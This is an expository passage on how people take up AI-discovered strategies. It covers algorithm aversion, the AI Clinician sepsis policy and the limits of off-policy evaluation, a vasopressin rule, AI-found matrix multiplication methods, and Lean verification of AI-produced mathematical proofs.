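In the network and kitchen experiments, people rejected good strategies without knowing that they came from a machine. When people do know, their attitude to machines also matters, and research on that attitude seems to have produced mixed results.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion*. Participants in their experiments chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and relying on a human's. Those who had watched the model perform were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more readily than the model's.

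Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while in the earlier paper, seeing mistakes was what put people off. This is a particular problem for counterintuitive strategies, which often look like mistakes at first. Someone who watched only a machine player's first three moves, for example, would have seen it lose 150 points.

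Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. If this is true of experts in general, the people best able to use a strategy discovered by AI may be among the most reluctant to adopt it.

#### Whether people find out who was right

In a 2024 review of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. This tended to happen when the AI was better than the person, which suggests that people overruled it too often or in the wrong cases.

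Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined those studies and found that only ten of the 74 had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session without being told the correct answers.

Berger and colleagues compared human-AI teams with their better member. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, teams scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better member. With both explanations and feedback, they scored about 0.30 above, although the true figure could be zero or slightly negative. Explanations may make advice more persuasive without helping people tell whether it is right, and feedback would let them check.

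None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But the pattern fits the transmission experiments, where players saw their own scores and their models' scores throughout. It also suggests that some of the distrust in earlier research arose because the experiments gave people no good way to judge the machine.

### How far these results carry

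The network strategy was beyond people who had played for only five minutes, but it is not superhuman. Someone who played for a month might well find it. The researchers found no clear sign that extra practice in the first generation made people less wary of losses, but that practice covered only six networks.

The stakes were also tiny. The network study took about 14 minutes and paid an average bonus of €0.70, so a player who tried a strange strategy and failed lost only a few cents. And no participant had habits from a long career to give up. In the kitchen experiment, two rounds of experience that seemed to contradict a correct tip probably helped make people resist it, and a professional may have decades of such experience.

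Other differences make learning easier outside the laboratory. Professionals have months to study a new strategy, and can ask a teacher or discuss it with colleagues. They also belong to much larger groups. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues note that a difficult skill is less likely to die out in a large population, because someone will usually master it and can teach the others. Go professionals took up the engines' corner patterns within a few years, despite habits dating from childhood.

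A clear score is probably the hardest feature of these experiments to find outside the laboratory. In the network task, the better strategy could earn 2,650 points rather than 2,000, and a learner could see the difference in minutes. Suppose a new treatment raises survival from 80% to 83%. If one doctor uses it on 100 patients and another treats 100 similar patients the old way, the first will have more survivors only about two times in three. A colleague who imitates the doctor with the better record will often imitate the wrong one.

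## An AI treatment policy for sepsis

Hospital records show which drugs many thousands of patients received and whether they survived, so they provide more evidence for judging a new treatment than one doctor's results. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used such records to train the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses. They estimated that its choices were better than those of the doctors it had learned from. Other researchers dispute the estimate because it is based entirely on patients whom human doctors had treated.

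### Fluids and vasopressors

In sepsis, an abnormal immune response to an infection damages the body's own tissues and organs. Blood vessels lose their tension, blood pressure falls, and the organs may receive too little oxygen. Komorowski and colleagues call sepsis the third leading cause of death worldwide.

Antibiotics fight the infection, and two other treatments support the circulation. Intravenous fluids add volume to the blood. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, tighten the vessels and strengthen the heartbeat, which raises blood pressure almost at once. Doctors usually aim for an average arterial pressure of at least 65 mm Hg. A patient whose pressure stays low despite fluids, and who needs vasopressors, may be in *septic shock*.

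Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage the organs, and too much vasopressor is also dangerous. When a patient's blood pressure drops, one doctor may give another litre of fluid while a second starts the vasopressor norepinephrine. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) write in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that after decades of research, doctors still don't know how much fluid individual patients need or when to start vasopressors.

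### From hospital records to doses

The researchers trained the AI Clinician on 13,666 admissions to intensive care at a teaching hospital in Boston. They turned each stay into something like a game with a final score:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A computer then grouped similar steps into 750 *states*.
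2. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, the lowest being none. The 5 × 5 combinations are the 25 possible *actions*.
3. The *reward* came only at the end. It was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days after admission and −100 if not.
4. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. If 100 patients in state 517 received action 8, and 30 of them were in state 40 four hours later, the probability of that move was 30%.

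With these probabilities, the program could calculate the expected reward of any *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state. It began with a random policy, switched to a better action in each state where it found one, and repeated this until no switch increased the expected reward.

The AI Clinician could learn only from doses that doctors had already given, whereas AlphaGo could test an unusual move by playing on against itself. The researchers also removed any transition that appeared fewer than five times. The AI Clinician could therefore recombine doctors' choices but not invent a treatment.

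Komorowski and colleagues then compared the AI Clinician's choices with doctors' decisions in 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. It also recommended less fluid on average. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctor's dose was lower in three cases out of four.

Some doctors already favoured starting a low dose of vasopressor early to avoid giving so much fluid. The AI Clinician adds a specific dose for each of 750 patient states. No one could memorise nearly that many, so a doctor who wanted the policy's full advantage would have to defer to it.

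### Why matching patients can mislead

In the 128 hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients who happened to receive the doses that the AI Clinician recommended. It was higher when doses were further above or below the recommendation.

The severity of the illness could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose doctors give low doses to mildly ill patients, 5% of whom die, and high doses to severely ill patients, 40% of whom die. A policy of low doses for everyone would match only the treatment of the mildly ill. Patients whose treatment matched the policy would therefore have a mortality of 5%, even if following it would kill many of the severely ill.

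Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's makers, tested this kind of evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using their own sepsis policy trained on records from the same Boston database. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, then did the same for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

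### Estimating what would have happened

The main evidence for the AI Clinician is a calculation called *off-policy evaluation*, which uses patients treated under one policy to estimate the results of another. The basic method is importance sampling. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives them more weight if such a match was unlikely. A patient's weight is

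*w* = ∏ₜ π₁(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π₀(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

- *s*ₜ is the patient's state at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action the doctor took.
- π₁ is the probability that the new policy would take that action in that state.
- π₀ is the probability that doctors take it.
- ∏ₜ means multiplying the ratios for all the steps together.

Suppose the policy always takes the same action in a given state, and doctors take that action with probability 0.2 at each of three steps. A patient whose treatment matches the policy at all three steps counts (1 / 0.2)³ = 125 times. A patient whose treatment differs at any step counts zero times, because π₁ is zero there.

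Only about 8 patients in 1,000 would match by chance, so each has to represent 125. The estimate then depends on those 8 patients alone. If one of them dies, the estimated mortality is 12.5%, and if two die, it is 25%.

Longer stays make the problem much worse. Patients in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps on average. Even if doctors chose the policy's action half the time, only one patient in 16,384 would receive the policy's action at all 14 steps.

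Komorowski and colleagues made two adjustments. First, they softened the policy so that it took its preferred action with probability 0.99 and one of the others with probability 0.01. In the example, a matching patient would count about 121 times. A patient whose treatment differed from the policy once, with an action that doctors also choose 20% of the time, would count about 0.05 times. This brings nearly every patient into the calculation, but the few who match still dominate it.

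They also divided by the total of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the possible range of −100 to +100 but adds some bias. Without that step, Gottesman and colleagues got values for their own policy that were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

#### An estimate that looks too good

In the 128 hospitals, the doctors' policy scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's scored 84.5. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, describes the potential gain as a fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

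A formula from Gottesman and colleagues gives a rough way to check this:

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200*m*)

Here *m* is mortality, *T* is the number of steps, and γ is the factor, 0.99 for the AI Clinician, that makes later rewards count slightly less. With 14 steps, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score corresponds to a mortality between 1% and 2%.

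Either improvement would be astonishing, given that Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed. Better use of two familiar treatments might save many lives, but such a favourable estimate is also a reason to doubt the method that produced it.

### Objections and replies

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that, under the same kind of evaluation as in the original study, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors did.

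Komorowski and colleagues reply that the calculation discards patients who received drugs, so it evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. In explaining the odd result, they also concede that the method can rank an absurd policy above the doctors when the matching patients are unusual. They argue that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. But a policy could recommend more vasopressor on average and still match mostly patients who were likely to survive anyway.

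#### Too few matching patients

Gottesman and colleagues counted how many patients contributed to such an estimate. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they were not typical of the group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

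Those figures are for an unsoftened policy that was not the AI Clinician, but the AI Clinician has the same problem. The records can support a fairly reliable estimate for a policy close to what doctors already do, because it has many matches, but a policy that departs from current practice has few. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) therefore conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote that article.

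The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices. In the 2018 study, the team sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatments.

#### What the records leave out

A doctor may give a patient more fluid because of something nobody entered in the database. If such patients also die more often, the fluid will look harmful. The calculation can adjust for severity only as far as the recorded variables capture it, and grouping patients into 750 states discards some of that information.

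The sepsis program that Gottesman and colleagues trained in 2018 tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Doctors had left no comparable patients untreated, so the program rated a rarely used approach as potentially better.

Komorowski and colleagues say their rule against rare transitions protects the AI Clinician from this mistake. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions in the training data matched its recommendation. That is some protection against very unusual advice, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

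They also simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the average result of the treatments it learned from, but not that it can predict the results of different ones. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag checked such a prediction. Because they used a sepsis simulator, they could run the new policy after estimating its value from records. The estimate was optimistic, and the policy performed poorly.

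#### A crude reward

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient survives. Jeter and colleagues argue that this prevents it from learning the link between blood pressure and vasopressors, the drugs that raise it. The four-hour steps may also hide that link. If a patient's pressure plunges and then recovers on a vasopressor within the same step, the record can look as though a doctor gave the drug to someone with normal pressure.

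They built their own version, using one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mm Hg. The AI Clinician's developers reply that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little. Both points are fair, so the case is a reason to check the AI Clinician for the same failure, but it isn't evidence that the failure exists there.

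Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about the reward itself. Treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can later worsen survival, which is what patients care about. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their guidelines that rewarding blood pressure alone could teach a program to give excessive vasopressors. But survival provides only one result for about 14 decisions, and it doesn't measure how well a survivor recovers.

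The AI Clinician's makers also describe it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and call for tests on real-time data and in clinical trials.

### What doctors do with the advice

Doctors may ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one, so what happens to patients doesn't depend only on the quality of the policy. Several of the AI Clinician's makers have studied how AI advice, including advice with explanations, affects what doctors prescribe, for example in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

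In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors for six simulated patients and then saw an AI's suggestions. Their first prescriptions varied widely, although they all had the same information. After seeing the suggestions, they changed the dose in 105 of 228 cases (46%). Some of the advice was unsafe, and physicians did not always stop it. Those who missed unsafe advice more often tended to have started further from the average dose, but this link could have been due to chance.

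#### Changing a poor recommendation

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined a different sepsis model's advice and what doctors made of it. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's policy scored higher overall than the doctors' own. The advantage disappeared for complicated patients, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems. The average again hid weaker results, here in the cases where a doctor might most want help.

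They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat patients described in up to six complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. For each physician, one case came without advice, and the others came with one of three types:

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
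| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. It still influenced them, since they chose exactly the AI's plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and they were about as likely to choose it when it was poor as when it was good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away from it, with a little more or less of one treatment, and those plans were often good. A few wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient.

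The apparent gain over having no advice, from 47.1% to 56.3%, could be due to chance. The difference from "options to avoid" is less likely to be, and it suggests that giving doctors more freedom to reason for themselves does not necessarily improve their decisions.

The expert ratings are a sensible standard for catching bad advice, but they can't identify a dose that is better than the one experts would choose. If an AI found a treatment that saves lives but that experts wrongly reject, it would count as a mistake in this experiment. Studies that label some advice as unsafe have the same limitation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried out the simulated cases agreed with the researchers' safety labels 93% of the time, which shows that the labels reflect medical opinion.

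#### What an explanation can add

The AI Clinician's developers tried to explain its policy by working out which patient measurements best predicted whether it would recommend each drug, and the predictors they found were sensible. Jeter and colleagues object that this reveals nothing about why it recommends a particular dose for a particular patient, and the developers agree that their method does not explain individual cases.

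Even with a clear explanation, a doctor may learn that the program recommends norepinephrine because of a patient's high lactate and low urine output, find this reasonable, and still not know whether patients treated that way live longer, which is the main question. Berger and colleagues found that in other work on human-AI teams, explanations were associated with better results mainly when people learned the correct answer after each case. But a doctor in intensive care never learns what would have happened to the same patient on another dose.

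Doctors may also object to being advised at all on some decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, critical-care clinicians felt more friction when an AI advised on routine choices, such as treating low blood pressure, than on discretionary ones, such as how much fluid to give. Unlike the general algorithm aversion found in laboratories, this friction depends on the decision as well as the source of the advice.

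### A rule for starting vasopressin

A later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to address the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Doctors can add this drug when norepinephrine does not raise a patient's blood pressure enough.

The researchers trained their model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, according to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). They then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from external datasets. The study covered 232 hospitals in total.

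Lesnick, who reviewed the paper for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, gives the main differences between the model's recommendations and what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median start after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this ratio means a mortality of about 35%. That gain is still large, but it is more believable than the one estimated for the AI Clinician.

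The vasopressin rule is easier to evaluate because it concerns when to start one drug, not the doses of two treatments every four hours, so more patients' treatment will match it by chance. It is also easier to adopt, since doctors can follow the general pattern of starting vasopressin sooner, while the norepinephrine dose is lower, without consulting the model for every patient.

The external validation shows that the result does not depend on the habits of five Californian hospitals, but it offers much less protection against confounding. If doctors everywhere delay vasopressin for a type of patient who is more likely to die for other reasons, early treatment will look beneficial in every hospital. Adding ten thousand records with the same bias would narrow the estimate's margin of error but would not remove the bias.

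Earlier randomised trials are another reason for caution. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, notes that trials of vasopressin in sepsis, including VASST and VANISH, found no significant reduction in mortality. These trials did not test the new rule, so they don't refute it. But the rule would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients, and its benefit would have to come from better timing or selection. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* uses later observational research to argue that the severity of the shock matters more than fixed time limits.

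Lesnick calls the study interesting but not practice-changing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. The word "reduced" in the headline implies causation, but the study found only an association.

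### What would justify using the policy at the bedside

Newer sepsis policies often face the same obstacle. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests its policy on old records rather than live patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies language models to the problem and estimates the value of their policies with separately trained evaluation models, so errors in the model that selected a policy are less likely to inflate its estimated value. But the evaluation models also learn from doctors' past decisions. The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues randomised the advice but used written cases instead of live patients.

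HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the makers of the vasopressin rule plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally. If hospitals simply switch it on and compare later patients with earlier ones, other changes in care could explain any difference. Introducing it at randomly chosen hospitals first would cost little extra and show much more clearly whether it helps.

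Before anyone acts on such a policy, it should run silently on live data while doctors treat patients as usual. This would reveal practical faults that old records can hide, such as a recommendation that relies on a laboratory result not yet reported. Specialists could also look for dangerous recommendations, especially for very sick patients and in patient states where doctors seldom took the recommended action. Passing these checks would justify a trial by making obvious harm less likely, but it would not show that the policy benefits patients.

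The trial should randomly assign patients or hospitals to usual care or care with the policy's advice, and compare survival and harms such as organ damage. Random assignment spreads the sicker patients evenly between the groups, including those whose severity the database doesn't capture. If usual mortality is 40% and the vasopressin rule cuts it to 35%, the trial would need about 3,000 patients, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that size is expensive, but it is possible because sepsis is common.

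Doctors in the trial should use the policy as they would in routine care. If they can change its doses, a good result would support using the policy to advise doctors, not letting it set doses automatically. The trial should take place in hospitals that did not supply the training data. Monitoring should continue after the trial, because a policy can become outdated as other treatments change.

A clear reduction in deaths would justify using the policy for similar patients even if nobody could explain all of its doses. The evidence for the AI Clinician falls well short of that, but it does support testing whether some patients do better with less fluid and earlier vasopressors. The vasopressin study provides a simpler rule and better reasons to test it, but a doctor who adopted that rule today would still be assuming that the records captured everything important about how sick each patient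 was.

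## Algorithms and proofs that can be checked without being understood

Checking a new method for multiplying two small matrices takes a few lines of algebra, whereas testing the vasopressin rule would take a trial of about 3,000 patients. Anyone can do the algebra without knowing how the method was found, so an AI system's opacity matters much less here.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

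A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to run neural networks. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and the second has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has four entries:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *ae* + *bg* | *af* + *bh* |
| Bottom | *ce* + *dg* | *cf* + *dh* |

This takes eight multiplications. In *Gaussian Elimination Is Not Optimal* (1969), the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

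- *m*₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- *m*₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *m*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- *m*₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *m*₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *m*₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- *m*₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The rest is addition and subtraction:

- top left = *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇
- top right = *m*₃ + *m*₅
- bottom left = *m*₂ + *m*₄
- bottom right = *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆

It isn't obvious that these formulas work. Multiplying out the brackets for the top left entry settles the matter:

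(*ae* + *ah* + *de* + *dh*) + (*dg* − *de*) − (*ah* + *bh*) + (*bg* + *bh* − *dg* − *dh*) = *ae* + *bg*

Every other term cancels. The other three entries work out the same way, so a patient 15-year-old can prove the method correct without knowing how Strassen thought of it.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it is little help with a single pair of 2×2 matrices, but it saves work on large ones. Swapping the order of two matrices can change their product, but the proof never swaps factors, so each letter can stand for a block of numbers. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 8 × 8 = 64. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, repeating the method ten times cuts the number of multiplications to about 26% of the usual figure.

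### What AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for matrix multiplication formulas into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, was based on AlphaZero.

For 2×2 matrices, the board is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube of cells. Its three dimensions stand for the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. Eight cells contain a 1, one for each product the answer needs, such as *ae* in the answer's top-left entry, and the rest contain 0. On each move, the program picks a multiplication such as (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*), chooses which entries of the answer it counts towards, and subtracts its contribution from the board. When every cell is 0, the moves add up to a correct method. The program loses a point per move, so it learns to use few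 multiplications.

A finished game contains everything needed to prove that its algorithm is correct. For 4×4 matrices, the board has 4,096 cells, and anyone can write a short script that adds up the listed multiplications and compares the total with the starting board. The script doesn't depend on AlphaTensor's network.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method is correct only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

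AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970, but his relies on swapping the order of factors, so it can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices divided into blocks.

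People soon improved on both programs. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. They did it by rearranging AlphaTensor's own solution until one multiplication became unnecessary. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then found a 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices that needs no complex numbers. These are the methods for 4×4 matrices that also work on blocks:

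| Method | Where it works | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everywhere | 64 |
| Strassen, 1969 | Everywhere | 49 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Modulo 2 | 47 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Complex numbers | 48 |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | Wherever division by 2 is possible | 48 |

#### Does anyone use them?

No widely used software library seems to have switched to the 48-multiplication method. Going from 49 to 48 saves only 2% of the multiplications each time the method is applied to blocks, and on modern chips the extra additions and data movement can easily take more time than that saves.

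Rounding is another obstacle. The proof holds for exact numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, a machine that keeps four digits might calculate the top right entry with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *f* = 0.123 and *h* = 1,000. The standard formula gives 1 × 0.123 + 0 × 1,000 = 0.123. Strassen's formula first calculates 0.123 − 1,000, which rounds to −999.9, and then adds 1,000 to get 0.1.

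An algorithm's speed also has to be measured, because it can't be confirmed with algebra. DeepMind had AlphaTensor search for methods that run fast on two particular chips, and reported that the methods it found multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms. That speedup may not hold on a different chip.

AlphaEvolve has had more practical effect on other problems. Google says that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and that a better way to divide up a matrix calculation shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. Google tested the scheduling rule in simulations and then on its own machines, so the evidence is statistical, as it would be for a medical treatment. The rule is a few lines of readable code, which Google's engineers preferred because they could debug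 it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can check them case by case. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, and a referee can miss a gap. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof. AI companies mostly use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

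The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and breaks the proof into steps small enough for a mechanical rule to check. One rule, for example, allows the step from "6 is even" and "the square of an even number is even" to "36 is even". A small part of Lean called the *kernel* applies the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. A person or an AI can find the steps by any means, including thousands of bad guesses, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

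The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 10 is 0. The claim that *n* − 10 = 0 has more than one solution is false in ordinary arithmetic, where only 10 works. But the kernel will accept a proof of it for Lean's natural numbers, because every number from 0 to 10 works. The definitions in research mathematics are far more complicated, which makes such mistakes harder to spot.

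The largest test of the system so far came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks:

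1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The exported proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound.

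The first and third checks deal with the gap the kernel leaves. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported later in November that nobody outside the team had confirmed the formal statement, but these two checks did confirm it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

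Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released a larger and more uneven collection, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 42% of the problems, about 156, have a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

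OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and it promised to fix them quickly and keep earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI made its first corrections the next day. It withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and it revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error.

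A wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean catches. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Waiting for Lean verification would no longer take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job for which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant.

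There is still little outside confirmation of the manuscripts. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, thought seven relevant, and found that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

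At least one of the manuscripts' claims has gained unexpected support. One manuscript contains an argument that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis implies this weaker claim. The manuscript's conclusion is therefore true, although its argument could still be wrong.

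Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures matter a great deal for judging results that lack a sound Lean proof, though they make no difference to results that have one. If a model correctly solved 300 problems out of 4,000 and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 2% of the remaining 3,700, then 74 of its 374 apparent successes, or about one in five, would be wrong.

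### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that this can happen, with a paper and a Lean version.

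In OpenAI's construction, an outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, which the official problem allows. Three days later, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" but its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and generally accepted before it considers a prize. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

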